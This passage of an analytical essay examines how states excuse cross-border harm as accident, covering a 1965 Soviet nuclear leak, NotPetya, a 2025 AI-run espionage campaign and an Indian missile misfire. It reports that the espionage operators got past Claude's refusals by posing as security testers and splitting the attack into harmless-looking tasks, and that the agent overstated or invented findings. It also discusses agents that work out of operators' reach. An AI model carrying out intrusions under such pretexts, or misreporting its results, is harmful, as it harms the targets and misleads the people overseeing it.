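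The fullest American account comes from Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear tests. *Journal of Glenn T. Seaborg* (Seaborg, 1989) describes a meeting of senior officials four days after the explosion. John McCone, the director of the CIA, reported unusual acoustic signals and substantial debris over Japan, and felt strongly that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty. Seaborg wanted to announce that it had not. The others agreed with him that they should not regard the explosion as a violation, but thought it unwise to say so publicly. Nearly everyone seemed to think the venting (a leak from an underground explosion) was accidental.

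Washington had therefore settled on an accident before Moscow had offered any explanation at all.

President Lyndon Johnson approved a public statement the same day, largely because his advisers expected Japan to detect the debris and announce it first. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1965) reported "a certain amount of venting", too little to expose anyone measurably, and said the State Department had asked the Soviet government for information.

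Three days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, brought a complaint of his own. On 12 January, American engineers in Nevada had run a nuclear rocket reactor called Kiwi until it destroyed itself, and Moscow suggested that this might have violated the treaty. The American diplomat Llewellyn Thompson said he hoped the complaint had nothing to do with the American inquiry. Dobrynin replied that both events "may have been accidents", according to the State Department's volume of diplomatic records, *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

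This remark is the closest anyone on the Soviet side came to claiming a malfunction, and it was wrong about both events. The Americans had destroyed their reactor on purpose, in front of invited journalists, and the Soviet engineers had meant to break the surface. Dobrynin may not have known what his own country's engineers were doing. An envoy can sincerely pass on a false excuse, so his sincerity is poor evidence that it is true.

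The Soviet Union formally replied on 25 January that the explosion had taken place deep underground and that the leak was too insignificant for any fallout to have left Soviet territory. It did not mention an accident.

American officials had evidence to the contrary. According to a draft response of 3 February, which Seaborg reproduces, American aircraft over the Sea of Japan had collected fresh fission fragments from the test. Japan's weather bureau had measured 60 micromicrocuries of radioactivity per cubic metre of air, 200 times the normal level of 0.3. The dose was harmless, but the radioactivity was outside the Soviet Union.

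### What the debris could not show

The debris proved that the explosion had leaked across a border. To learn whether the engineers had expected a leak, Washington needed to know how deep they had buried the device.

A buried explosion vaporises the rock around it. If enough rock lies above, most of the radioactive material stays trapped. American testers came to use a rule of thumb in which the minimum depth in metres is about 120 times the cube root of the yield in kilotons. For 140 kilotons, that is roughly 620 metres. The Soviet engineers buried their device at about 180 metres, which makes sense only if they wanted the ground to erupt.

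By contrast, the American test Baneberry, on 18 December 1970, released radiation by accident. Its yield was about 10 kilotons, for which the rule gives a burial depth of about 260 metres, and the testers buried it slightly deeper than that. It still opened a fissure 315 feet long and sent up a cloud 8,000 feet high. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) reports that it exposed 86 workers to radiation and that the Canadian authorities detected particles from it. From air filter samples alone, a Canadian scientist could not have ruled out that the Americans had made a crater deliberately.

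But the depth at Chagan does not prove that anyone meant to break the treaty. The treaty forbids explosions that spread radioactive debris outside the country's borders, and the engineers may have expected the debris to settle within the Soviet Union, since Semipalatinsk is thousands of kilometres from Japan. American officials were planning to take a similar risk, and had told the Senate that properly designed crater experiments would be possible under the treaty.

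Of the four explanations for the hypothetical port, a knowingly tolerated risk seems to fit Chagan best. The engineers chose to let radioactive material escape and took a chance on how far it would travel. Their fallout forecasts would show how reckless that was, but the Soviet Union held them.

Both governments had already considered how to check a device's purpose. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Soviet Union demanded in 1961 that the nuclear powers be allowed to inspect every device used in a peaceful explosion, so that nobody could disguise a weapons test as one. When the agency raised the same worry in late 1964, Thompson did not see how the United States could get assurances against this without revealing the technology of its own devices.

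In July 1965 the agency proposed a wider test ban with a procedure for suspicious events. A state could ask for an explanation, then demand an inspection, and withdraw from the agreement if the other side refused. An accused state could also clear its name by requesting an international inspection, a step that a guilty state would have found risky to copy. The 1963 treaty gave innocent states no such option.

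McCone did obtain more information about Chagan. Warner (1965), in *DCI Briefing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, records that on 4 February McCone gave members of Congress a new analysis based on recent and "very sensitive" information, but does not say what it was. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper told the meeting that he considered the test a deliberate violation, contrary to the easy agreement of 19 January that it was an accident, though he accepted that others might read the evidence differently.

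### American leaks and crater tests

The United States was in a weak position to insist on a strict reading of the rule because its own underground test, Pike, had leaked radioactive debris on 13 March 1964. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told President Johnson that there was no evidence that anyone had detected the debris abroad, but that some might have drifted into Mexico.

Plowshare was a bigger difficulty because crater explosions release debris by design. U. Alexis Johnson's 1964 *Memorandum From the Deputy Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs* describes an argument inside the government about what the treaty meant by debris being "present". The Atomic Energy Commission proposed to treat debris as absent if its concentration was small compared with the limits in health guidelines. The arms control agency objected that nothing in the treaty's text allowed for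 small amounts. Alexis Johnson left the dispute open, but noted that the United States could use the commission's reading to rebut Soviet charges if an American accident led to them.

The Soviet reply of January 1965 made a similar argument. It claimed that too little debris had escaped to reach another country, whereas the commission wanted to argue that a small amount reaching another country did not violate the treaty. If Washington had insisted that any detectable trace was a violation, it would have given up its own defence in advance.

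Seaborg saw this at once. When Rusk, the secretary of state, read him the Soviet reply over the telephone on 25 January, Seaborg suggested treating the leak as insignificant and letting the matter go. He said the United States needed "breathing room" because nobody could guarantee that an underground test would not leak, and his own experts still could not fully explain Pike. He then had lunch with weapons scientists who wanted to fire a 10-kiloton crater shot called Palanquin. He noted that approval would be difficult, especially given the furor over the Soviet leak.

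That afternoon William Foster, the director of the arms control agency, proposed a stern note warning Moscow that a repetition would endanger the treaty. Seaborg objected that such a note would seriously restrict American testing, and offered a short press release instead. His colleagues edited and issued the release, which repeated the Soviet claim that the leak was insignificant and added only that the United States was continuing its own evaluation.

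On 3 February the officials agreed to tell Moscow that its answer was unsatisfactory. Foster again wanted to demand that it not happen again, and Seaborg recorded that he had succeeded in keeping the reply "down to a lower level". The draft still asked for an assurance that the Soviet government would comply strictly in future. That same day, Seaborg wrote to the White House asking for permission to fire Palanquin.

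This is unusually direct evidence that the United States softened its response because it wanted to run its own tests. But it comes from the diary of the man who softened the response, and he may have overstated his influence. The other officials had been reluctant to call the leak a violation on 19 January, when they thought it accidental and harmless. They may also have wanted to protect the CIA's sources. Washington's interest in testing probably explains the mild wording better than it explains the decision to make no public charge. A government that runs its own AI agents inside foreign networks could have a similar reason to accept a rival's claim of malfunction, even if it doubts the claim.

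The Americans fired Palanquin on 14 April. On 29 April Dobrynin delivered a protest about a recent Plowshare experiment, so each side now had a complaint against the other. Seaborg took the protest for a political move, perhaps ahead of talks about the two countries' "mutual problems" with such programmes. Britain's prime minister, Harold Wilson, told Parliament in March 1966 that a Soviet test in January 1965 had released a small amount of debris (Hansard, 1966), but he did not call it a violation. The treaty survived, and the Soviet Union faced no visible penalty.

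### Carson's thesis on tolerated cover stories

The political scientist Austin Carson has a different explanation for why governments don't dispute a rival's story. In *Secret Wars* (2018), he argues that great powers sometimes detect each other's covert interventions and keep quiet about them to stop a conflict from spreading. Exposure would bring demands for retaliation and make restraint humiliating. Shared silence lets both sides hold back and shows each that the other wants to.

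One of his main cases is the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. American intelligence heard them speaking Russian over the radio, but the US government said nothing publicly because it feared that public outrage would push it towards a wider war. This silence differs from cases such as the NotPetya malware of 2017, where nobody believed Russia's denial and the victim openly contradicted it.

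For Chagan to fit the thesis, American officials would have had to know that the Soviet story was false and leave it unchallenged because they feared escalation. The first condition is only partly met. In January most of them believed the accident story themselves, so they were not tolerating a cover story about intent. But they knowingly repeated the claim that the leak was insignificant without publishing their evidence of debris abroad. Seaborg had pointed out the contradiction to Rusk that morning.

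The motive fits less well, because nobody in Seaborg's account worried that the leak might lead to fighting. Thompson did fear that the quarrel over Kiwi would harm the treaty, and one could stretch Carson's idea of escalation to include a return to atmospheric testing. But the United States itself announced the leak within four days, which suggests it was not trying to protect a rival's secret. A simpler explanation is that both governments expected their own tests to leak again and neither wanted a precedent.

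Later events support this explanation, though not perfectly. The National Security Archive cites a State Department document describing a tacit "gentleman's agreement against publicizing venting incidents". This is the kind of collusion Carson describes, but it was meant to keep the issue out of politics and protect nuclear testing from public criticism, which mattered more to Washington than to Moscow.

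The Americans went on complaining in private. When they protested about leaks in January 1975, Moscow answered that its authorities "were and are taking the measures" needed to comply, according to the State Department's *Telegram 301860 From the Department of State to the Embassy*. The department's *Telegram 133038 From the Department of State to the Embassy* records that an American official replied in June that the Soviet Union was expected to succeed as well as to try. Moscow said in July that it had nothing to add. In effect, the two governments were arguing about the standard of care. Washington demanded success, although Seaborg had told his colleagues ten years earlier that no tester could guarantee it.

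The restraint had broken down by 1987, when Washington publicly accused Moscow of violating the treaty with a test on 25 February. Officials would not say where the debris had landed or how much there was, because that would reveal how they had collected the intelligence (NZPA-Reuter, *Soviet N-test attacked*, 1987). Both countries were still testing, so a shared interest in letting tests leak cannot fully explain when they kept quiet and when they did not. Within months the Soviet Union responded as Seaborg's generation had reason to fear, by formally accusing the United States of the same violation (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Tests Released Radioactive Isotopes, Soviets Say*).

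## NotPetya and an espionage campaign run mostly by AI

Under the Limited Test Ban Treaty, whether an underground explosion was a violation depended only on where its debris fell. The closest thing to an agreed limit on cyberattacks also depends on intent. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts, including Russian, American and Chinese members, recommended that states avoid cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure". The recommendation is voluntary, and its wording leaves room for a government to blame a malfunction, admitting the damage but denying that it intended any.

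Two years later, malware called NotPetya damaged infrastructure in Ukraine and far beyond. The attackers had disguised it as a criminal scheme, and investigators discovered this largely by examining the malware, which was on victims' computers all over the world. In 2025 a hacking group used an AI agent for most of an espionage campaign. The best evidence of the group's aims was in the records of the company that ran the model, but a government that ran its own model would hold those records itself.

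### The attack of June 2017

NotPetya began to spread on 27 June 2017. Baglow reported in *UK Foreign Office Condemns Russia For NotPetya* that it was disguised as Ukrainian tax software. The software was M.E.Doc, which many companies in Ukraine used for their accounts and tax returns. The attackers had secretly taken control of its updates, so customers received the malware from a supplier they trusted.

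From there it spread by itself from computer to computer. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (2018), it exploited a flaw in Microsoft software that had become public through a leak of US National Security Agency tools, and it infected about 200,000 computers. The malware scrambled the data on each one and demanded about $300 in bitcoin to restore it.

NotPetya disrupted banks, power, airports and the metro in Ukraine, according to the Australian foreign ministry's statement *Australia attributes NotPetya malware to Russia*. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reported that the Danish shipping company Maersk lost $300 million and that ports closed worldwide. Heritage Valley, which runs two hospitals in Pennsylvania, lost access to critical computer systems, including those for surgery and radiology, for about a week. The White House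 later put the total damage at billions of dollars.

### How the disguise failed

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported the next day that paying the ransom could not have restored anyone's files. Ordinary ransomware gives each victim a code from which the criminals can work out the key to the files. NotPetya displayed a random code, so its creators could not have worked out the key from it. They also had no infrastructure to accept the payments, according to IBTimes UK.

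Hijacking a supplier's updates takes patience and skill, and people capable of that would probably have managed to collect money if they had wanted any. The useless ransom demand is therefore unlikely to have been the work of incompetent criminals. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw signs of "a high level of planning, research and technical capability", according to WiredGov's *Russian military ‘almost certainly’ responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack*.

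This made ordinary crime unlikely but did not identify a state, so investigators compared NotPetya with earlier attacks. Within days, the Slovak security firm ESET linked it to a group that had already attacked Ukrainian companies and whose tools and methods the firm recognised.

| Date | Time since the attack | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June 2017 | 1 day | Payment could not restore the files |
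| 1 July 2017 | 4 days | Ukraine's security service blamed Russia |
| 15 February 2018 | Nearly 8 months | Britain blamed the Russian military, and the United States did so hours later |
| October 2020 | More than 3 years | American prosecutors charged six Russian officers |

Lack of evidence does not explain all of the delay before public attribution in February 2018. The Washington Post reported in January 2018 that the CIA had concluded with high confidence by November 2017 that Russian military hackers were responsible for NotPetya. The political decision to attribute the attack came about three months after that conclusion.

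Britain said the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible for NotPetya, the highest level of assessment its cyber centre uses, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Foreign Office minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*. The Kremlin called the accusation groundless. Of the governments that blamed Russia that week, only the United States said there would be international consequences, the Council on Foreign Relations observed. A month later, Washington sanctioned the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

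The criminal charges came much later and were more specific. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) names six members of the GRU's Unit 74455 and lists what each allegedly did. Four are accused of developing parts of NotPetya. The charges don't list an order to release it, so they leave open who made that decision. They are only accusations, against men who lived in Russia. The department thanked Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter for their help, so private companies were already contributing to attribution before any of them sold AI agents.

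Russia could hardly have claimed that NotPetya was a malfunction, because someone had to write the false ransom demand, and people do not prepare cover stories for accidents in advance. Once a disguise like this is exposed, it can be strong evidence of intent.

### Whether NotPetya spread further than its authors wanted

Axios reported ESET's estimate that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. British officials said the main targets were Ukrainian but that the malware's "indiscriminate design" had caused it to spread further, including to Russian businesses. According to the Express Tribune's *US, Britain blame Russia for 'NotPetya' ransomware attack* (2018), an AFP story, the two governments saw the attack as a Kremlin effort to destabilise Ukraine that "spun out of control".

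The Russian victims are the best evidence that NotPetya spread further than planned, since the GRU had little to gain from disabling companies at home. Making the denial more believable seems a weak reason to accept that damage, because the denial convinced hardly any of the accusing governments.

But damage can be foreseeable even if it is unwanted. A multinational company with an office in Ukraine also has to file Ukrainian taxes, and its Ukrainian computers may share a network with those in Copenhagen or New Jersey. People skilled enough to build NotPetya should have known this. As with the crater at Chagan, the attackers most likely knew there was a risk of foreign damage and tolerated it. The forecasts that would show how large they thought the risk was are in their own files.

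Russia never offered the partial excuse that it had meant to hit only Ukraine. That would have admitted the attack on Ukraine, which was most of the offence. With ordinary malware, a government can at most say that the program spread further than intended. If an AI agent chooses its own targets, the government has a broader excuse, because it can also say that no person chose them.

### Merck and its insurers

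Most victims of a state's cyberattack will never receive money from the state, but some have insurance. The American drug maker Merck put its losses from NotPetya at about $1.4 billion. Its property insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded hostile or warlike action by a government or its forces. The insurers therefore wanted to show that Russia was responsible.

A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2023. The appeals judges held that the exclusion required some kind of military action, so it did not cover an attack delivered through a civilian company's accounting software, even if a government was behind it. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case.

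Merck thus got a favourable ruling without anyone having to settle attribution. Later policyholders may find attribution harder to avoid. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required separate cyber policies to exclude losses from some state-backed attacks and to set out how the parties will decide whether a state was responsible. If a state then claims that its AI agent acted on its own, a company damaged by the attack may want the claim to be true, because an accident might not count as a state-backed attack. The company's own government could meanwhile be arguing that the claim is false.

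### Denials that nobody believes

Russia's denial failed to persuade the governments that accused it, but it may still have been useful. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) examines why governments keep running covert operations that almost everyone can see through. The usual definition of a covert operation comes from a 1948 American directive, which required that the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" for the operation if it was uncovered. Cormac and Aldrich argue that many famous operations never met this standard. American newspapers discussed the CIA's training of Cuban exiles before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, and President Nasser of Egypt sent a Christmas card to the people running Britain's secret war against his forces in Yemen.

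They distinguish whether others can see who is responsible from whether the responsible government admits it. The usual definition combines the two. An operation can be visible but unacknowledged, which they call implausible deniability. British officials in the 1960s had drawn a similar distinction. They called an operation untraceable if nobody could prove Britain's part in it, and merely deniable if there was arguable evidence but ministers could still deny it in Parliament.

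A denial can be useful in several ways even if it isn't believed. It lets a government show its strength to a rival without forcing the rival to respond, which is close to Carson's argument about tolerated cover stories. Cormac and Aldrich point to February 2018, when dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria and silence about their role helped to defuse the crisis. Doubt also slows organisations that need agreement among many members, such as NATO, so the damage is done before they finish investigating.

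Deniability can also protect leaders at home. Senior officials can deny that they knew of an operation and punish subordinates as "rogue elephants". They could instead blame an AI agent, which would not defend itself in court or publish its own account.

Although a malfunction claim is a partial admission, it has some of the same benefits even if few people believe it. A rival that wants to avoid a fight can pretend to accept it, and allies who disagree about intent will struggle to agree on a response. But unlike silence, the claim concedes facts that the victim can use in court, and it makes the government look unable to control its own weapons. Cormac and Aldrich observe that Russia's unacknowledged operations helped it cultivate an image of omnipotence. Apologizing for an AI that acted on its own would damage that image.

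They also warn that ambiguity has drawbacks for the government that creates it. Rumours and unexplained incidents can raise tension over time, and covert operations become less precise and more likely to have unintended consequences. If a government has excused one deliberate attack as a malfunction, it will have more trouble convincing anyone when an agent really does malfunction.

### Whether proxies still pay

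Governments have long acted through proxies, such as criminal gangs or contractors, so that they can deny involvement. The political scientist Justin Canfil argues in *The illogic of plausible deniability* (2022) that this may no longer benefit them in cyberspace.

Proxies can cause problems for a sponsor even when they are cheap to hire. They may pursue their own profit, attack something the sponsor wanted left alone, or reveal who they work for. Sponsors accept these risks partly because using a proxy makes them harder to blame. If victims learn to trace proxies to their sponsor and are willing to hold it responsible without courtroom proof, the sponsor still runs the same risks but gains much less protection from blame.

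Canfil disagrees with Cormac and Aldrich less about whether anyone believes a state's denials than about what happens when no one does. NotPetya partly supports both views, although serving officers rather than proxies allegedly built it. The United States and its allies publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, and the US government imposed sanctions a month later. Russia paid no compensation, and the blame and sanctions evidently did not stop the officers' unit, which allegedly tried to break into the Georgian parliament's network in 2019.

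Russia still seems to find proxies worth using. Chatham House's *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* describes groups that attack Ukraine and its allies with very different degrees of Russian involvement. Some have links to the GRU, and some receive money at arm's length. Others have the authorities' quiet tolerance or merely share the Kremlin's aims. Chatham House says these groups give Russia plausible deniability, partly because their membership keeps changing.

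Using an AI agent as a proxy avoids some of the problems of using people. It cannot defect to a rival or boast to a journalist, and a government can run as many copies as its computers can handle. It may still go beyond its instructions. In human proxies, this unreliability is only a disadvantage to the sponsor, unless it later helps to support a denial. A government's claim that its AI agent malfunctioned rests entirely on such unreliability, and every break-in that nobody ordered makes the claim easier to believe.

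A cautious government might have a contractor run the AI agent, since the law makes a private group's acts harder to attribute to a state.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected a hacking group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and spent ten days tracing the operation and closing accounts. It published its findings that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

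The AI agent did 80 to 90% of the work. It explored the targets' networks, found weaknesses, broke in, and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. Anthropic could tell that people were not doing this by hand because the requests came too fast, often several per second, and the model read far more data than it wrote.

That percentage measures labour, and people kept the most important decisions. They chose which organisations to attack and approved the move from exploring a network to breaking into it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of which data to take. In one example from Anthropic, the agent worked for one to four hours, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

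Anthropic estimated that a person made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. If each of the 30 targets counts as a campaign, people made at most 120 to 180 such decisions, and fewer in practice because most of the intrusions failed. Even very light supervision can therefore leave dozens of traces of human intent.

A government accused of such a campaign could cite the 90% figure, which would be accurate, to support the false excuse that its AI had run the operation.

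The agent also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Its operators did not want this behavior, but they had certainly ordered the operation. Proof that an agent made mistakes during an attack is therefore weak evidence that the attack itself was unintended.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so the operators falsely told it that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms testing defences. They also divided the work into tasks that each looked harmless. Like NotPetya's ransom demand, the lie is good evidence of intent, because operators who weren't planning an attack would have had no reason to tell it.

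But the same lie could also serve as a prepared excuse. Someone who found only the false instructions might believe that the agent had strayed from a real defensive exercise, which is close to what the accused government says about the invented port. The rest of the record contradicts this, because people who could see which organisation the agent had reached repeatedly told it to continue.

### Who was behind it

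Anthropic said with high confidence that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, but published no grounds for that conclusion. China denied involvement and did not claim that an AI had acted by itself. It had no reason to, since a flat denial was enough while the evidence stayed private.

Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* says the campaign fits China well. Many of the country's state-affiliated hacking groups operate like businesses, breaking into a broad range of organisations and selling what they find to government and commercial customers. But the article also says that the tools were fairly unsophisticated and that Russian, Iranian or North Korean hackers could have run a similar campaign. Without whatever else Anthropic knew, the fit is therefore only weak evidence for attributing the campaign to China.

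Just Security reported that some outside researchers also questioned how effective the campaign had been, given the invented results, and that some experts thought Anthropic should have released more detail, such as sample instructions from the hackers. A day after its announcement, the company corrected its claim of thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. These doubts mostly concern how impressive the campaign was and who ran it, and they hardly affect the finding that people directed it.

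Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, since it argued that the abilities behind the attack make Claude crucial for defence. But it also disclosed that hackers had got Claude to attack governments, which a company would be unlikely to invent about its own product.

The company gave more of its reasons in a later case, which at least lets others dispute them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group that attacked more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian or connected with military drones. Anthropic connected the group with Russia because one operator spoke Russian, because its targets and methods matched Russian state espionage, and because public reporting had linked it to Midnight Blizzard, security researchers' name for a Russian state hacking group.

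Even good reasons for attributing an operation to a state may not identify the person who ordered it. Malik and colleagues propose three separate findings for an AI cyber operation: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. In the 2025 campaign the system belonged to an American company, so relying on the first finding alone would implicate the wrong country. Malik and colleagues think the third finding can't currently be made for China, because no public record documents how orders for offensive cyber operations pass between its Ministry of State Security and its army.

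AI may also make it less reliable to compare attackers' tools and methods, which helped ESET identify the group behind NotPetya. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that different attackers who use the same AI agents will leave similar traces, at least in the early stages of an attack. Its authors supply their own security model, so they have an interest in the problem. But Anthropic reached a compatible conclusion after investigating campaigns run by criminals and lone individuals that would recently have required a skilled team. It concluded that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

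For a malfunction claim, this matters mainly at the beginning, because a state that nobody can identify has no need to explain itself.

### Records held by an outside provider

The evidence that people directed the 2025 campaign came from Anthropic, which could see the hackers choosing targets and giving approval as they used its model. An investigator at one of the 30 targets would have seen only the effects, which were fast, automated and consistent with a machine acting alone.

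Like the computer in the wreckage of the Zaporizhzhia drone, such records are beyond the accused government's reach. They could also clear a government that was telling the truth. If an agent had strayed from its practice targets during a real exercise, the provider might be able to confirm that the operators had named only those targets and had tried to stop the agent.

However, the provider's customer is not always the attacker. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a victim's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the account would have pointed to an innocent company. A provider may also see only part of an operation, and that part might look harmless. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) report that attackers are already splitting their work among models from different companies. In one case that came to light in February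 2026, attackers who compromised Mexican government bodies and water utilities had used both OpenAI's models and Claude.

Outsiders also have to trust the provider. An accused government can say that an American company is serving American interests, and the company may be reluctant to publish records that would reveal customers' secrets or teach other hackers how to avoid detection. An independent body that could inspect the records in confidence would help, but a rival state would still have to trust that body. Chatham House's *Holding cyber proxies to account* (2026) recommends formal arrangements between governments and private companies, with clear obligations and protection from liability, so that those that control the infrastructure can contribute more.

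All of this depends on the attacker using somebody else's model. Just Security points out that Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign only because the hackers chose a proprietary model whose maker could see what they were doing. Anyone can download and run an open model without its maker watching. Mittelsteadt and colleagues find it even more concerning that somebody could launch sophisticated attacks with an open model running on private computers, beyond the reach of any AI company or cloud host.

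If the group had run its own model, the instructions and approvals would have existed only on its own machines, where a government could have deleted them, edited them or withheld them as military secrets. The victim could not treat the lack of outside records as evidence that the government ordered the attack, because those records would be about as likely to be missing after a real accident with a military's own agent.

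Hackers in 2025 may have risked exposure by using models that companies could monitor because those models were the best available. As open models improve, hackers have less reason to take that risk. A military has good reasons besides deniability to build or adapt its own model, since few armed forces would want a foreign company to read their plans.

### Agents without operator contact

A government that runs its own model still has to communicate with it. A victim may intercept the instructions sent to an agent inside its network, or trace the servers that relay them. In March 2026 researchers who study autonomous cyberweapons warned that this risk could lead states to prefer agents that need no contact. Each task operators do for an agent, such as setting up the servers it runs on, also increases the risk that somebody will trace the operation to them. A government may therefore have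 reason to give an agent more independence even in an operation that the government directs.

Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article by the same researchers, describes small AI models that attackers could install on a victim's computers to make tactical decisions without outside guidance. Google's threat analysts have already seen early versions of AI-powered malware in real use. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, Ukraine's computer emergency team documented in June 2025 that Russian hackers had deployed a program that got its commands from a language model during the attack. Such a program still has to connect to a model somewhere, and whoever hosts the model may keep a record, a risk that malware carrying its own model avoids.

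Governments have reasons besides deniability to use an agent that works alone. It is faster, and it is harder to detect because it can read files where it finds them and send back only the valuable ones. A government would want much the same design for ordinary espionage, so the lack of contact does not prove that it was preparing an excuse.

Attackers have previously released weapons that they could not supervise. Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and became public in 2010, could work inside a plant with no internet connection, and it later turned up in several other countries. But Stuxnet's code checked for a particular arrangement of industrial equipment before doing damage, and analysts inferred the intended target from those checks. An AI agent may contain no comparable checks. The same general model could attack a port, defend it or test its security,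 depending on instructions that the agent might erase before anybody captured it.

The researchers worried most that operators would actually lose control. They note that cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because people were in charge and could pause, redirect or abort them. Operators cannot do this with an agent that is out of contact. The lack of contact would also make a false claim of malfunction more believable, since the operators could truthfully say they did not know what the agent was doing and could not have stopped it.

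In the invented port case, that would weaken the argument that the cyber unit watched its agent for four days and did nothing. But the victim could instead base its case on the decision to release the agent. If the government chose an agent that nobody could monitor or recall, it knowingly accepted that the agent might hit the wrong target, and the victim can hold it responsible for that choice without proving that anyone selected the port. The government's best answer would be that it had confined the agent to a practice network and had good reason to think the agent could not get out. It would then have to produce evidence of the confinement, which is easier to examine than a commander's intentions.

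The researchers propose requiring approval from senior members of the executive and a written risk assessment for high-risk operations with such agents. Those documents would be some of the best evidence of what a government expected its agent to do. But a government that already planned to claim a malfunction would have a strong reason not to write them.

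## An Indian missile in Pakistan and Russian drones in Poland

An AI agent shutting down a port would be new, but unmanned weapons have already crossed borders, and governments have had to explain why. On 9 March 2022 an Indian cruise missile landed in Pakistan, and India blamed a technical malfunction. No AI was involved, but this was fully a malfunction claim, and as far as anyone can tell the launch was an accident. On the night of 9 September 2025 more than 30 Russian drones flew into Poland. Russia offered no clear explanation, and Polish prosecutors closed the case a year later without saying publicly whether anyone had sent the drones there deliberately.

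### The missile at Mian Channu

Pakistan's air force noticed a fast object over India at 6.43 in the evening. The object turned abruptly towards Pakistan and came down near the town of Mian Channu at 6.50, after less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace. It damaged civilian property but hurt nobody. It was a BrahMos, a supersonic missile that India developed with Russia. FORCE's *Defence Minister Addresses the Parliament on Missile Misfire into Pakistan* (2022) describes this one as an unarmed practice version.

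Pakistan's military disclosed the launch the next day. The Wire (2022) noted that India's defence ministry acknowledged it only the day after that. According to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022), the ministry called the incident "deeply regrettable", ordered a high-level inquiry and attributed the launch to a technical malfunction during routine maintenance.

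India's admission came too late to be strong evidence of an accident. Pakistan already had a radar track and the wreckage, so a denial would have failed, and two days was long enough to invent a false story. A warning while the missile was still in the air would have been much better evidence. It would have given Pakistan a slim chance to shoot the missile down, and India would have had to commit to an explanation before it knew where the missile would land or what Pakistan could prove.

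Pakistan found the explanation too simple. *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (2022), from Pakistan's Press Information Department, sets out a demand for a joint investigation and seven questions for India. Most concern safety, such as whether Indian missiles stay ready to fire during maintenance and why this one did not destroy itself in flight.

The question about the flight path bears more directly on intent. A missile that turns is probably following a route that somebody loaded, though a practice missile might easily carry one left over from an exercise. Pakistan also asked whether India's armed forces had really been handling the missile, or "some rogue elements". The answer would hardly matter legally, because a state is responsible for soldiers who exceed their orders. But officers who can launch missiles on their own authority might well frighten a neighbouring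 country more than a faulty circuit would.

### Why Pakistan held back

Pakistan did not fire back. Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, thought it significant that the missile hit neither a military target nor civilians. Pakistan did not explain its restraint in its statement of 12 March, so any account of its reasons is partly guesswork.

Retaliation would have achieved little once the missile had landed. Nobody had died, no second missile followed, and a country starting a war would be unlikely to begin with a single unarmed missile. India might conceivably have been testing how quickly Pakistan's air defences reacted, but that would have been very dangerous against a nuclear-armed neighbour. Pakistan therefore had good reason to think an accident likely before India had said anything, much as American officials did after the Soviet explosion of 1965. The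 US State Department later said it had no indication that the incident was anything other than an accident.

Calling the launch an accident also suited Pakistan. Its military spokesman said the misfire reflected very poorly on India's technical skill, and the government could ask other countries to notice how India looked after its missiles. If Pakistan had accused India of an attack, people would have asked why it had not responded.

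This restraint might not have held if the missile had landed somewhere worse. Pakistan warned that, with such short distances and response times, a misinterpretation could lead to "counter measures in self-defence with grave consequences". An Indian government lawyer later agreed that the launch could have led to war, although he was defending an officer's dismissal and had a reason to stress the danger.

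### From a technical fault to three officers

On 23 August 2022 the Indian Air Force blamed three officers for not following standard operating procedures, and the government dismissed them the same day. Janes, a defence publisher, contrasted this finding with the ministry's first statement. An air force source had told Janes in May that the inquiry was focusing on a group captain and several other officers.

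Both explanations can be true if a breach of procedure during maintenance caused the missile to fire. But the inquiry blamed people, whereas the ministry had first blamed the machine. In the terms used for the invented port, the explanation changed from a real accident to carelessness.

India's change of explanation probably makes the accident slightly more credible, although a changed story often suggests a lie. India issued its first statement two days after the launch, before any inquiry could have reported, so its account of the cause was little more than a guess. A government that had prepared a false excuse would have had more reason to stick to it. The second explanation was also more embarrassing for the air force, and it blamed people who could dispute it. It would have been more suspicious if India had first said that officers fired the missile during a drill, then claimed a technical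 fault only after Pakistan protested.

The change in India's account makes "malfunction" a less credible explanation. India blamed a technical fault before it could have known the cause. It may have done so in good faith, because a technical fault is the least painful explanation to give first. A state whose AI agent has just attacked somebody would be tempted to do the same.

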